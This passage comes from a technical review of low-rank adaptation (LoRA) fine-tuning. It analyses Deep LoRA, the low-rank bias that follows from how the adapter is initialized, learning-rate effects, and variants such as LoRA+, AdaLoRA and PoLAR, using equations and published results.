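The comparison also leaves out the usual remedies for overfitting. Both adapters were trained until the training loss converged, and the final models were compared. In practice, someone with little data would often set some of it aside and stop training when the score on that portion began to fall. If LoRA's score peaks early and then declines, early stopping could remove much of Deep LoRA's advantage. The paper also doesn't compare Deep LoRA with other common options such as weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of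 the adapter during training).

In the conference version of the paper, Yaras and colleagues explain that they used a single baseline because, to their knowledge, no follow-up to LoRA had explicitly dealt with overfitting, particularly with few examples. However, at least one other method, AdaLoRA, was relevant, and they mention it in their review of related work. AdaLoRA also gives different matrices different ranks, but does so explicitly, by scoring directions during training and pruning the weakest. Deep LoRA is supposed to do this implicitly, so AdaLoRA would have been the natural method to compare it with.

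Finally, both models are small and old. BERT dates from 2018 and has about 110 million parameters, and T5-base has about twice as many. Larger models often need fewer examples to learn a task, so Deep LoRA could have less overfitting to prevent. Yaras and colleagues proposed further tests on other kinds of model, such as image-generating diffusion models, which are often fine-tuned on a handful of examples.

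### Later evidence

No one appears to have published an independent test of Deep LoRA on a current language model. Two broad 2026 comparisons of LoRA variants give reason to be cautious about any small advantage over LoRA, though neither is evidence about Deep LoRA in particular.

*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods under one protocol with an extensive search of training settings. The methods needed different ranges of learning rates, and once each had a suitable one, ordinary LoRA often matched or beat the others. When a variant did better, the gain was usually marginal and did not hold in every setting. The paper concludes that "improper learning rates give a false sense of LoRA advancements".

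*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. In one sweep over eight learning rates, LoRA's score ranged from 52.8 to 75.5. At the fourth rate, LoRA+ led LoRA by 4.6 points, 74.7 to 70.1, but when each method used its own best rate, the lead shrank to less than 0.1 points. In another sweep, LoRA+ led by 6.3 points at the second rate, but LoRA scored higher when each method used its best rate, 48.2 to 47.6.

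These differences are larger than Deep LoRA's average gain of 2.8 points on GLUE. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method makes it a less likely explanation for that gain, but a search over four widely spaced values on a single task can easily miss a method's best rate by a factor of two or three. The gain on CoLA is harder to dismiss because it is 9 points, although a poor learning rate can cause a difference that large too.

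More broadly, researchers don't yet know how to exploit implicit regularization reliably in real fine-tuning, or which adapter designs and optimizers would produce it, according to a 2026 survey by Li and colleagues. A useful next experiment with Deep LoRA would take fairly little compute. It could train a current open-weight model on a few hundred examples, search learning rates finely for every method on every task, and include LoRA baselines with a small starting scale and with early stopping.

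## Why does ordinary LoRA use all the rank it is given?

A depth-two factorization has a low-rank bias only when its factors start small and balanced. LoRA's adapter $BA$ is a product of two factors, but $B$ starts at zero and $A$ starts much larger. At first, how fast each direction of the update grows does not depend on its own size, just as in a single matrix, so weak directions grow alongside strong ones. How long this phase lasts depends on the size of $A$, which was unusually large in the BERT experiments where every LoRA adapter ended with numerical rank 8.

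### Why the factors stay unbalanced

Suppose that $\alpha=r$, so that the update is simply $\Delta W = BA$, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta W$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -G A^\top, \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -B^\top G .$$

By the same argument as for any linear factorization, gradient flow keeps the difference $AA^\top - B^\top B$ constant. The factors are balanced when this difference is zero, but in LoRA it equals $A_0A_0^\top$, where $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$, so gradient flow never balances them. They can become nearly balanced relative to their own size only if both grow far beyond $A_0$.

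The update itself changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\Delta W}{dt} = -\,G\,A^\top A \;-\; BB^\top G .$$

At the start, $B$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the update moves as $-G\,A^\top A$. This is the full fine-tuning step $-G$ multiplied by a fixed random matrix. If $-G$ has singular value $p$ for an input direction $v$ and its matching output direction, the update grows along that pair at the rate $p\,|Av|^2$, compared with $p$ at depth one.

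### A random filter on the gradient

Several papers describe LoRA as ordinary fine-tuning with compressed gradients. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) derives this result for a frozen $A$ and shows that it also holds for ordinary LoRA, up to an error on the order of the learning rate cubed. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) credits the FLoRA paper with the observation that LoRA compresses gradients by a fixed random projection. FLoRA resamples the projection throughout training, which largely recovers the performance of training the full matrix.

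If the entries of $A$ have standard deviation $\tau$, then $A^\top A$ equals $r\tau^2$ times the identity on average. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) considers an initialization that makes this average exactly the identity, so LoRA follows the full gradient plus random noise. It finds that with a common, smaller initialization, the noise almost cancels the gradient, which slows learning. With $r=8$ and $\tau=0.02$, $A^\top A$ passes on only 0.3% of the gradient on average. A higher learning rate can compensate for this.

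The filter lets through only $r$ input directions, regardless of how strong or already large they are. After the first few steps the update therefore has rank $r$, unless the accumulated gradient has a lower rank. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) points out that a random start preserves the most important gradient directions only by luck. The method chooses the starting directions from gradients along a short stretch of training, and gives more rank to layers whose gradients are spread over many directions. Deep LoRA also takes its directions from a gradient, but uses only the first gradient.

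### How long the early phase lasts

As $B$ grows, the second term in the equation for $\Delta W$ becomes important. Suppose that the data pull on a few separate direction pairs that never turn, and that $A$ sends their input directions to perpendicular outputs. Let $q$ be the strength of the update along one pair, and let $c$ be the starting value of $|Av|^2$ for its input direction. The equations for $A$ and $B$ then give

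$$\frac{dq}{dt} = p\,\sqrt{c^2+4q^2}\,.$$

While $q$ is well below $c/2$, the speed is $cp$, which does not depend on $q$, so each direction behaves as it would in a single matrix. Once $q$ is well above $c/2$, the speed is close to $2qp$, the depth-two speed law, and the direction behaves as it would in a balanced product of two matrices.

For a random $A$, $c$ is about $r\tau^2$. This table repeats the earlier example with two constant pulls, one twice as strong as the other, for $r=8$ and a matrix of width 768:

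| Standard deviation of A's entries | c | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the BERT comparison) | 8 | 0.50 |
| 0.036 (one over the square root of the width) | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 (common software) | 0.003 | 0.03 |

A single matrix gives 0.50, and a balanced two-factor product that starts at 0.001 gives 0.03. With the large $A$ that Yaras and colleagues used, LoRA has essentially no low-rank bias until the update reaches a strength of about 4 in some direction. With the smaller $A$ that common software uses, gradient descent would favor strong directions about as much as it does in a balanced product. LoRA therefore lacks a low-rank bias only when $A$ is large.

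Even a LoRA adapter biased toward low rank can have full numerical rank, because numerical rank counts every singular value above about a ten-thousandth of the largest. A rough calculation suggests that an eighth direction in the last row of the table would still count unless its pull were more than about a hundred times weaker than the strongest. In practice, people train with Adam, whose steps depend little on the strength of the pull, so weak directions grow faster than these equations imply.

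### Different learning rates for the two factors

Measurements on BERT are consistent with a nearly frozen $A$. When Balzano and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the sentence-similarity task STS-B with rank 8 and a learning rate of 0.0001, the norm of one factor hardly changed while the other's changed quickly. The factor whose norm hardly changed must be $A$, since $B$ starts at zero and the adapter does nothing until $B$ grows.

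Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *LoRA+*, treat this unevenness as a flaw. Their simplest model has one output, a rank-one adapter $ba^\top$ and one training example $x$. If the model's current error is $U$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its output by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(b^2|x|^2 + (a^\top x)^2\big)\,U .$$

The first term comes from training $a$ and the second from training $b$. $|x|^2$ grows in proportion to the network's width $n$, while the usual initialization keeps $a^\top x$ at a constant size. Hayou and colleagues show that no single learning rate keeps both terms at a useful size in very wide networks. Both stay useful if the rate for $b$ is constant and the rate for $a$ shrinks as $1/n$. They extend the argument to Adam and general networks, at what they call a physics level of rigor.

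LoRA+ therefore sets the learning rate of $B$ to a fixed multiple of the rate for $A$. The language models RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 were most accurate when the rate for $B$ was much higher. With Llama-7b, unequal rates raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 1.3%, but made almost no difference on the easier entailment task MNLI. The best ratios were roughly 4 to 8 for RoBERTa with LoRA's usual initialization and 2 to 4 for Llama. These are far below the models' widths, so the theory helps in choosing which factor should learn faster, but not by how much. The earlier comparison of LoRA variants also showed that most of LoRA+'s lead can disappear once ordinary LoRA's learning rate is well tuned.

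LoRA+ trains $B$ at a higher learning rate than $A$ to speed up learning, not to lower the rank. Under gradient flow, a learning-rate ratio of $k$ multiplies the size at which depth-two growth begins by $\sqrt{k}$. A ratio of 4 doubles that size, so LoRA+ should weaken the low-rank bias slightly.

If $A$ starts at zero and $B$ starts random, the early update is $-BB^\top G$, which limits the output directions instead of the input directions. In *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024), the same three researchers found that this works less well on average, possibly because the usual start tolerates higher learning rates. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) reports that starting both factors at nonzero values makes LoRA less sensitive to a learning rate that is too low. This could bring the factors closer to balance, but it would not restore the low-rank bias unless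 the factors also started small.

### What a smaller start changes

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of LoRA*, Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) analyzed LoRA when $A$ starts small. Their pretrained model is a product $W_2W_1$ that exactly fits an old target matrix. Fine-tuning uses one LoRA adapter on each factor to fit a new target, which differs from the old one by a rank-one matrix. They assume that this difference has the same singular directions as the old target and that training follows gradient flow.

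Training then has two phases. At first, both parts of an adapter grow exponentially along the directions that the new target requires, while the random remainder of $A$ hardly changes. A smaller starting scale $\tau$ makes this phase longer and the required directions more dominant. In the second phase, the error falls exponentially until the loss reaches a level that the theorem bounds by $2\tau^k$, where $k$ is a positive constant that depends on the pretrained weights. The time needed to reach this level grows only as $\log(1/\tau)$, so making $\tau$ ten times smaller adds a fixed amount of time.

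One layer's adapter also grows faster than the other's, because the gradient for each depends on the size of the other layer's pretrained weights. The faster one ends up making nearly all the change. This resembles the many unused adapters in the Deep LoRA experiment, although a two-layer linear model cannot show that BERT behaves this way for the same reason.

The theorem requires the two pretrained layers to have different strengths along the direction that changes. Xu, Min and colleagues suggest balanced pretraining as one way to satisfy their assumptions about the pretrained weights, but the theorem excludes exactly balanced layers because their strengths are equal. In their simulation, they multiplied one layer by 1.05 and divided the other by 1.05. Smaller initializations then led to lower final losses, as predicted.

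They also designed a spectral start, in which $A$ already points along the singular directions of the required change. Each singular value then evolves separately, and training reaches the new target to any desired precision, even when the change has rank above one. The method assumes that the required change is known, which it isn't in real fine-tuning. In this model, however, the first gradient for $W_1$ has exactly the input directions that the spectral start needs. This supports using gradients to choose starting directions, as in Deep LoRA and LoRA-GA².

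In a test more relevant to the BERT comparison, Xu, Min and colleagues used Adam to fine-tune the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They varied the standard deviation of $A$'s entries from 1 to 0.025, and smaller values gave lower losses on both the training and the evaluation data. Yaras and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for LoRA, the worst value in this range, so part of Deep LoRA's advantage may come from LoRA's poor initialization. The best scale could be different for BERT.

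### Does training reach a low-rank solution?

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, studied where LoRA training can stop rather than the path training takes. They use the fact that weight decay on two factors is equivalent to a nuclear-norm penalty on their product. Their main assumption is that full fine-tuning with this penalty has a best solution of rank $r^*$, no higher than LoRA's rank $r$. They also assume that the curvature of the loss stays between a positive number $\mu$ and a finite number $\beta$ among low-rank matrices near that solution.

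Gradient descent generally stops only where the gradient is zero and no direction curves downward. Kim and colleagues prove that within the region their assumptions cover, such a point is the best solution if $2\mu>\beta$. Real tasks rarely satisfy this condition. Otherwise, the point is either the best solution or a bad one that uses all $r$ directions, with

$$\sigma_r \;\ge\; \frac{2\mu}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r^*} .$$

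If $\beta=20\mu$, for example, the smallest of a bad solution's $r$ singular values is at least a tenth of the $r^*$-th largest. Bad solutions also lie far from the best one, so Kim and colleagues describe LoRA as "failing loudly". They argue, without proving it, that training usually avoids these solutions because it starts from a zero update and weight decay keeps the factors small.

The numerical rank of 8 in BERT does not show that LoRA failed in this sense, because a singular value can pass the numerical threshold and still be far too small to meet the bound. The assumption $r\ge r^*$ may also not hold for BERT. On the sentiment task SST-2, Kim and colleagues found that the highest rank of the full fine-tuning solution in any matrix was 749 without weight decay. It fell to 107 with weight decay of 0.001, to 5 with 0.005 and to 3 with 0.01. Without weight decay, there may be no low-rank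 best solution for LoRA to find, so one would expect it to use every available direction.

Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, asked when a low-rank best solution exists. If the inputs to a layer are the columns of a fixed matrix $H$, the training loss depends on the update only through $\Delta W\,H$. Different updates with the same product fit the training data equally well, and the nuclear-norm penalty can select one of low rank among them. They prove that a best solution exists whose rank $k$ satisfies

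$$\frac{k(k+1)}{2}\;\le\; m\cdot\mathrm{rank}(H),$$

where $m$ is the number of outputs of the layer. This requires neither a linear approximation of the network nor assumptions about the curvature of the loss.

The bound is often too loose to explain why rank 8 is enough. If $m=768$ and the inputs span all 768 dimensions, it allows any rank. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues derive tighter limits for attention layers, but with many examples, their estimate for one attention head of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B still reached 128, the highest rank possible for that head. In their experiments, adapters with ranks below the estimated threshold ended with a higher training loss, while those at or above it came close to full fine-tuning.

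A second theorem concerns the factors that LoRA trains. After an arbitrarily small random change to the penalty, every point with zero gradient has rank below $r$, provided that $r(r+1)/2$ exceeds a threshold of at least $m\cdot\mathrm{rank}(H)$. At $r=8$, $r(r+1)/2$ is 36. For a single Qwen head, $m$ is 128, so the condition fails however few examples there are, and the theorem does not conflict with LoRA adapters that use all eight directions. Nguyen-Chi and colleagues also construct losses for which training at any rank can get stuck at a zero update that is not the best solution.

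*On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves a convergence rate for LoRA on a general loss, which the results above do not, and it does so without assuming that the factors stay bounded. After $T$ steps, the smallest squared gradient norm so far is at most of order $1/\log T$, so halving the bound can require squaring the number of steps. If the factors stay bounded, the rate improves to $1/T$. The rate does not depend on $r$, and a zero gradient does not determine the rank of the solution.

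### Does every extra direction add error?

*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* argues that spare rank increases error and that implicit bias does not offset the increase. Its argument is about the update that fits the training data best. If the true update has rank $r^*$ and there are $n$ noisy training examples, the excess error of the best rank-$r$ fit grows in proportion to $rd/n$ once $r$ reaches $r^*$. The $r-r^*$ spare directions fit noise, and each adds an error of about $d/n$.

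This argument is sound when the data determine a single best fit, and it then applies to deep factorizations too. LoRA and Deep LoRA can represent the same matrices at a given $r$, so they have the same best fit. If both reach it, neither depth nor a small initialization affects the final update. The low-rank bias can help only if training stops before reaching the best fit or if many updates fit the data equally well.

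With few examples, many updates usually fit the training data. The proof that the error grows with $r$ requires $n$ to be larger than a constant times $rd$. For one BERT matrix at rank 8, $rd$ is 6,144, but the main Deep LoRA comparison used only 1,024 examples to train 72 adapters at once. The bound therefore does not determine which method should do better in that comparison.

The paper also states that every method producing a matrix of rank at most $r$ has error of at least order $rd/n$, even when the true rank $r^*$ is lower. As stated, this conflicts with another theorem in the same paper, in which a nuclear-norm penalty followed by truncation to rank $r$ achieves error of order $r^*d/n$, however large $r$ is. The proof of the lower bound uses targets of rank $r$, so it supports the claim only when $r^*=r$. A method biased toward low rank can therefore avoid the extra error from spare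 directions. Weight decay on LoRA's factors imposes the same kind of nuclear-norm penalty. It is unproven whether a deep factorization with small initialization also avoids the extra error, and the paper says that its results apply to an ideal minimizer, not to training with gradient descent or Adam.

Its synthetic experiment compares the two approaches on 64-by-64 matrices with a true rank of 4 and 2,000 examples. As the allowed rank increases from 4 to 32, the excess error of the supposed best fit rises from 0.33 to 1.83, while that of the nuclear-norm method stays at 0.27. The supposed best fit takes a single gradient step from zero and keeps the $r$ strongest directions of the result, so it is not actually the best fit to the data. Rank-32 matrices of this size have 3,072 free parameters, more than the number of examples, so many could fit the data exactly.

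The paper also reports fine-tuning two small language models with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 128, using 500 examples and seven random seeds. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the validation loss was 0.385 at rank 8, 0.403 at rank 64 and 0.519 at rank 128. For RoBERTa on the same task, the loss rose from 0.271 at rank 32 to 0.642 at rank 128, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Both increases in loss up to rank 128 were statistically significant, but a third comparison, on the paraphrase task MRPC, showed no clear difference.

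These results show that a high rank can hurt LoRA, but not that spare directions cause the harm. Every run used the same learning rate and the same scale, $\alpha=r$. The average strength of the filter $A^\top A$ is therefore proportional to $r$, so under gradient descent a rank-128 adapter initially learns 16 times as fast as a rank-8 one. Adam changes this ratio, but larger ranks still produce larger early changes in the layer's output. A learning rate that suits rank 8 could therefore make training unstable at rank 128, which would also explain why DistilBERT's loss hardly changed between ranks 8 and 64 and then jumped. Tuning the learning rate separately at each rank would show how much of the harm remains. Duranthon, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model*, calculate LoRA's test error exactly in a simplified model,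 but only for rank one, so their theory cannot be used to compare ranks.

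## When does a low-rank bias help fine-tuning, and when does it hurt?

A low-rank bias is most likely to help when the model trains on a few examples many times. It can hurt when the data contain more information than a low-rank update can store, as when a model trains on billions of tokens of code. Between these extremes, low-rank adapters often do about as well as full fine-tuning.

Arguments for low rank often merge three claims:

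- **Updates are low-rank.** Unrestricted fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by a matrix of low rank.
- **Low rank suffices.** A low-rank adapter can match full fine-tuning.
- **Low rank is better.** Keeping the rank low improves results on new data.

A fine-tuning update can have few free parameters without having low rank. The multiples of the identity matrix, for example, have only one free parameter, but all of them except zero have full rank. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* argues that fine-tuning a model needs few free parameters and concludes that LoRA "loses almost nothing", but needing few parameters does not imply that a low-rank update is enough.

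### Unrestricted updates can have high rank

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on code and mathematics. The resulting weight updates were not low-rank. Their ranks were 10 to 100 times as high as those of typical LoRA adapters and grew during training. According to *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), rank here is the number of singular directions needed to explain 90% of the update's variance, so tiny leftover singular values do not account for the result.

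A high-rank update does not mean that the task requires high rank. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, enough weight decay reduced the highest rank of any weight update in a fully fine-tuned model from several hundred to single digits. Many updates can fit the same data, and full fine-tuning on its own does not particularly favor the one with the lowest rank.

Balzano and colleagues found that full-width adapters in BERT had low rank, and they infer that full fine-tuning is highly compressible. But each adapter was a product of three factors, and this factorization can itself produce low rank. The experiment shows that a low-rank update can fit the task, but it doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning would find one.

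### When is low rank enough?

Biderman and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for the best learning rate for each method. Some runs continued pretraining on raw text, while others used questions with answers. The scores are the share of test problems solved:

| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.224 | 0.263 |
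| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 0.203 | 0.293 |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| Mathematics questions, 103 million tokens | 0.634 | 0.642 |

On raw text, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap widened with more data. On Python code, LoRA at rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion.

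On questions and answers, rank 256 closed most or all of the gap. Rank 64 was nearly enough for mathematics, where it scored 0.624. On programming, rank 64 scored only 0.417 and rank 16 scored 0.358. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics problems written in English are closer to the model's pretraining data than programming problems are.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines looked for a more general rule. It tested ranks from 1 to 512, with a separate learning-rate search for each setting. On two datasets for instruction following and reasoning, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar loss curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. Thinking Machines attributes this slowdown to the data containing more information than the adapter's parameters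 can store.

We can roughly test this rule on the earlier results, using the article's cited estimates of about two bits stored per parameter and about one bit of information per token. A rank-256 adapter on every attention and feedforward matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, so it could store about 1.3 billion bits. The raw text contains far more, 20 billion bits, and LoRA did fall short there. But a rank-64 adapter could store about 320 million bits, over four times what the programming questions contain, and it still did much worse than full fine-tuning, so capacity can't be the whole explanation.

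Where the adapters are placed also matters. Thinking Machines found that rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feedforward matrices, although both had about the same number of parameters. Large batch sizes also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attributes this to training a product of two matrices instead of a single matrix. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) likewise finds the same overall effect of batch size at ranks from 32 to 256, and little gain from raising the rank beyond a certain point.

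Some reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning also rest on weak comparisons. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* describes a 2022 re-examination, which found that earlier studies had often used the same data to choose a model and to report its score. When the re-examination used separate data for these two steps and 10 to 20 random seeds, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples.

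*LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found that rank 4 did as well as rank 64 in an image model, and presents this as confirmation of the low-rank hypothesis. The result is evidence only about whether low rank is enough, and it is not conclusive, because full fine-tuning of the larger model scored 0.018 higher over three seeds, with an uncertainty of 0.060.

### Reinforcement learning needs very little rank

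The strongest evidence that low rank can be enough comes from reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with a policy-gradient method, which makes high-reward answers more likely. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak performance as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment.

A rank-1 adapter should have enough capacity for training on rewards, because a reward for a correct answer carries only about one bit, however long the answer is. Training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, far more than it needs to store them. Methods that learn more from each attempt could need more capacity.

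In a larger experiment with a Qwen3 model and harder problems, training again progressed almost identically with LoRA at different ranks and with full fine-tuning. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a smaller independent test, also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning in supervised and reinforcement learning when data were limited. These results do not show that low rank is better, or that full fine-tuning would produce a low-rank update.

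### When is low rank better?

Low rank helps only if it prevents something harmful, such as overfitting. Thinking Machines' main supervised experiments give little information about this, because the model saw each example only once. In the Deep LoRA experiments, the model trained on the same few examples many times, and Deep LoRA's lead was largest with the fewest examples, as we would expect if it reduced overfitting.

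Evidence from larger datasets is less clear. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that fine-tuned Phi3 on 15,000 examples. Doubling LoRA's rank from 16 to 32 reduced average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks from 81.8% to 80.3%. Two ranks are too few to establish a trend, and overfitting may not have caused the drop.

Changing the rank can also change how the adapter trains. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that dividing the update by $r$, as LoRA does, can make gradients collapse at high ranks. Thinking Machines found that the same scaling made early learning curves almost identical across ranks, although the best learning rate still varied somewhat in longer runs.

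In Biderman and colleagues' main comparisons on code and mathematics, higher ranks generally gave better scores on the target task. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* nevertheless cites their work as evidence that too high a rank harms generalization.

Low rank helped Llama-2-7B keep its old abilities. After training on programming questions, the model averaged 0.509 on three tests of commonsense and science with a rank-64 adapter, compared with 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics, the model forgot nearly as much with a rank-256 adapter as with full fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning gave the better balance between learning and forgetting.

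*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less does not fully explain the difference. At some high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more.

Most of this evidence concerns a limit on rank that the user sets. A low-rank bias that arises from training could do less harm on large datasets, because it slows the learning of weak directions without preventing it. A full-width deep adapter could still reach high rank if fitting the data required many directions, though it might take a long time. Deep LoRA can't exceed its chosen rank $r$, and its comparisons with LoRA used at most 1,024 examples.

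### Choosing the rank by pruning

AdaLoRA reduces rank explicitly. It writes each update as $P\Lambda Q$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal, and adds a penalty that keeps the columns of $P$ and the rows of $Q$ close to perpendicular unit vectors. The entries of $\Lambda$ then act, up to sign, as singular values. During training, the method scores these entries across all layers and sets the least important ones to zero until the total rank meets a budget.

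The product has three factors, but the penalty prevents the outer two from growing with the middle one. Under gradient descent, how fast each entry of $\Lambda$ changes therefore does not depend on its size, so the rank falls because of pruning, not depth.

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Over-Parameterization for Generalizable Low-Rank Adaptation*, found mixed results for AdaLoRA. With Llama 2-7B, it scored 50.7% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 42.1% for LoRA. With T5-base, it averaged 81.6% on five language tasks, slightly below LoRA's 82.1%.

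AdaLoRA's scores depend on the gradient, which becomes a problem near the end of training. Suppose that the loss for two entries is

$$\tfrac12(\sigma_1-1)^2 + \tfrac12\cdot0.01\,(\sigma_2-1)^2 .$$

At the solution, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ both equal 1 and have zero gradient, so a gradient-based score cannot distinguish them. But setting $\sigma_1$ to zero raises the loss by 0.5, while setting $\sigma_2$ to zero raises it by only 0.005.

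In *Automatic Rank Determination for Low-Rank Adaptation via Submodular Function Maximization*, Gao and Tan (2025) therefore also use the curvature of the loss, which makes finding the best set of directions computationally intractable in general. They modify the curvature matrix to make the problem submodular, meaning that adding a direction helps less when the set already contains more of the others. A greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful remaining direction at each step, is then provably close to optimal for the modified problem.

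Their method outperformed existing ones on networks that solve differential equations, but they did not test it on language models. Their objection also matters less while AdaLoRA is still training, because the gradients have not yet vanished.

### Starting from informative directions

Other methods keep LoRA's rank limit and change its starting directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Crucial Role of Initialization for Matrix Factorization*, set one starting factor to the product of the pretrained matrix and a random thin matrix, and the other to zero. This Nyström initialization favors the pretrained matrix's strongest singular directions. With 1,000 examples per task, it raised the average score of the language model OPT-1.3B from 73.2 to 75.0. On commonsense tasks with the larger LLaMA-7B, the gain was only 0.5 points.

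The strongest singular directions may not be the best choice. *Least but not Last* (2026) starts from intermediate ones to better balance learning and forgetting. *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) uses Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, to select directions. Its results were best at ranks 32 and 64 in tests of ranks from 4 to 128.

LoRA-GA starts from the singular directions of the first gradient instead. In the T5-base comparison by Gao and colleagues, it averaged 87.8%, compared with 87.9% for full fine-tuning. None of these methods removes the rank limit, so their gains show that a low-rank adapter can underperform because it trains poorly, even when its rank is high enough.

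### Extra parameters that disappear after training

Gao and colleagues propose LoRA-Over, which adds parameters only during training. It splits each selected LoRA matrix into a chain of smaller tensors (multidimensional arrays) that together have more parameters than the original matrix. After training, it multiplies each chain back into a single matrix, so the finished adapter is no larger than an ordinary one.

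Gao and colleagues say that the extra parameters broaden the hypothesis space, the set of solutions the model can represent. But ordinary LoRA can represent every final update their method produces, just as it can represent every final update from Deep LoRA, so any benefit must come from how training proceeds.

However, the theory of deep factorizations does not predict a stronger low-rank bias for LoRA-Over. The method splits $A$ and $B$ separately after rearranging their entries, so low rank between the tensors need not mean low rank in the update. The decomposition also gives most tensors perpendicular unit columns and puts all the singular values in the last tensor, so the factors are neither small nor balanced at the start.

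On the five language tasks, LoRA-Over averaged 88.0%, about six points more than LoRA. Nearly all of the gain came from the two smallest datasets, CoLA and MRPC, where LoRA scored 69.4% and 68.4%, about the same as a model that always gives the more common answer. LoRA had probably learned too slowly on these datasets, since every method trained for only one epoch. The result is therefore little evidence that LoRA-Over reduces overfitting.

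The results on larger models are better evidence. When Gao and colleagues raised LoRA's rank so that it had as many trainable parameters as LoRA-Over, LoRA-Over still scored higher on grade-school mathematics, with 54.2% against 48.1% on Llama 2-7B and 74.0% against 72.2% on Llama 3.1-8B. The extra factors may help training, but their effect on rank remains unmeasured.

### Raising the rank that LoRA uses

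*PoLAR* (Lion, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that LoRA's updates are concentrated in too few directions. In rank-32 LoRA adapters on Llama-2-7B, the stable rank, which a few weak singular values barely affect, was often close to 1 and rarely above 2.

This is consistent with the full numerical rank of the LoRA adapters in BERT, because numerical rank counts weak and strong directions equally. An adapter can have full numerical rank even when nearly all of its strength is in one direction.

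PoLAR writes the update as $X\Theta Y^\top$. Training keeps the columns of $X$ and $Y$ close to perpendicular unit vectors, while the small matrix $\Theta$ starts at zero and can change freely. Because $X$ and $Y$ cannot grow along with $\Theta$, the growth of strong directions does not accelerate as it does in a balanced product. PoLAR raised the stable rank on six of eight commonsense tasks. On the other two, it was also no more accurate than LoRA, which Lion and colleagues take as support for the link between stable rank and performance.

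PoLAR's average accuracy was higher than LoRA's at every rank they tested on Llama-2-7B, but most of the gain came from one task, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The last column is calculated from the published scores:

| Rank | Average gain over LoRA, in points | Gain without WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.20 |
| 8 | +0.92 | −0.05 |
| 16 | +1.24 | +0.60 |
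| 32 | +1.53 | +0.40 |

Without WinoGrande, PoLAR has no advantage at the two lower ranks. Its advantage is broader on the smaller model DeBERTa-v3. Averaged over four seeds, PoLAR scored 88.9 on eight language tasks, compared with 88.2 for LoRA, and did better on six of them.

PoLAR and Deep LoRA have similar structures but opposite aims. Both place small trainable matrices between outer matrices whose columns start out orthonormal. Deep LoRA uses three small matrices, which bias the update toward a few strong directions, while PoLAR uses one, which is meant to spread the update over more directions. Each method outperformed LoRA in its own tests, so the improvement may come partly from the outer-matrix design they share. Training both on the same tasks, with from a few dozen to many thousands of examples, would show whether the better design depends on the amount of data.
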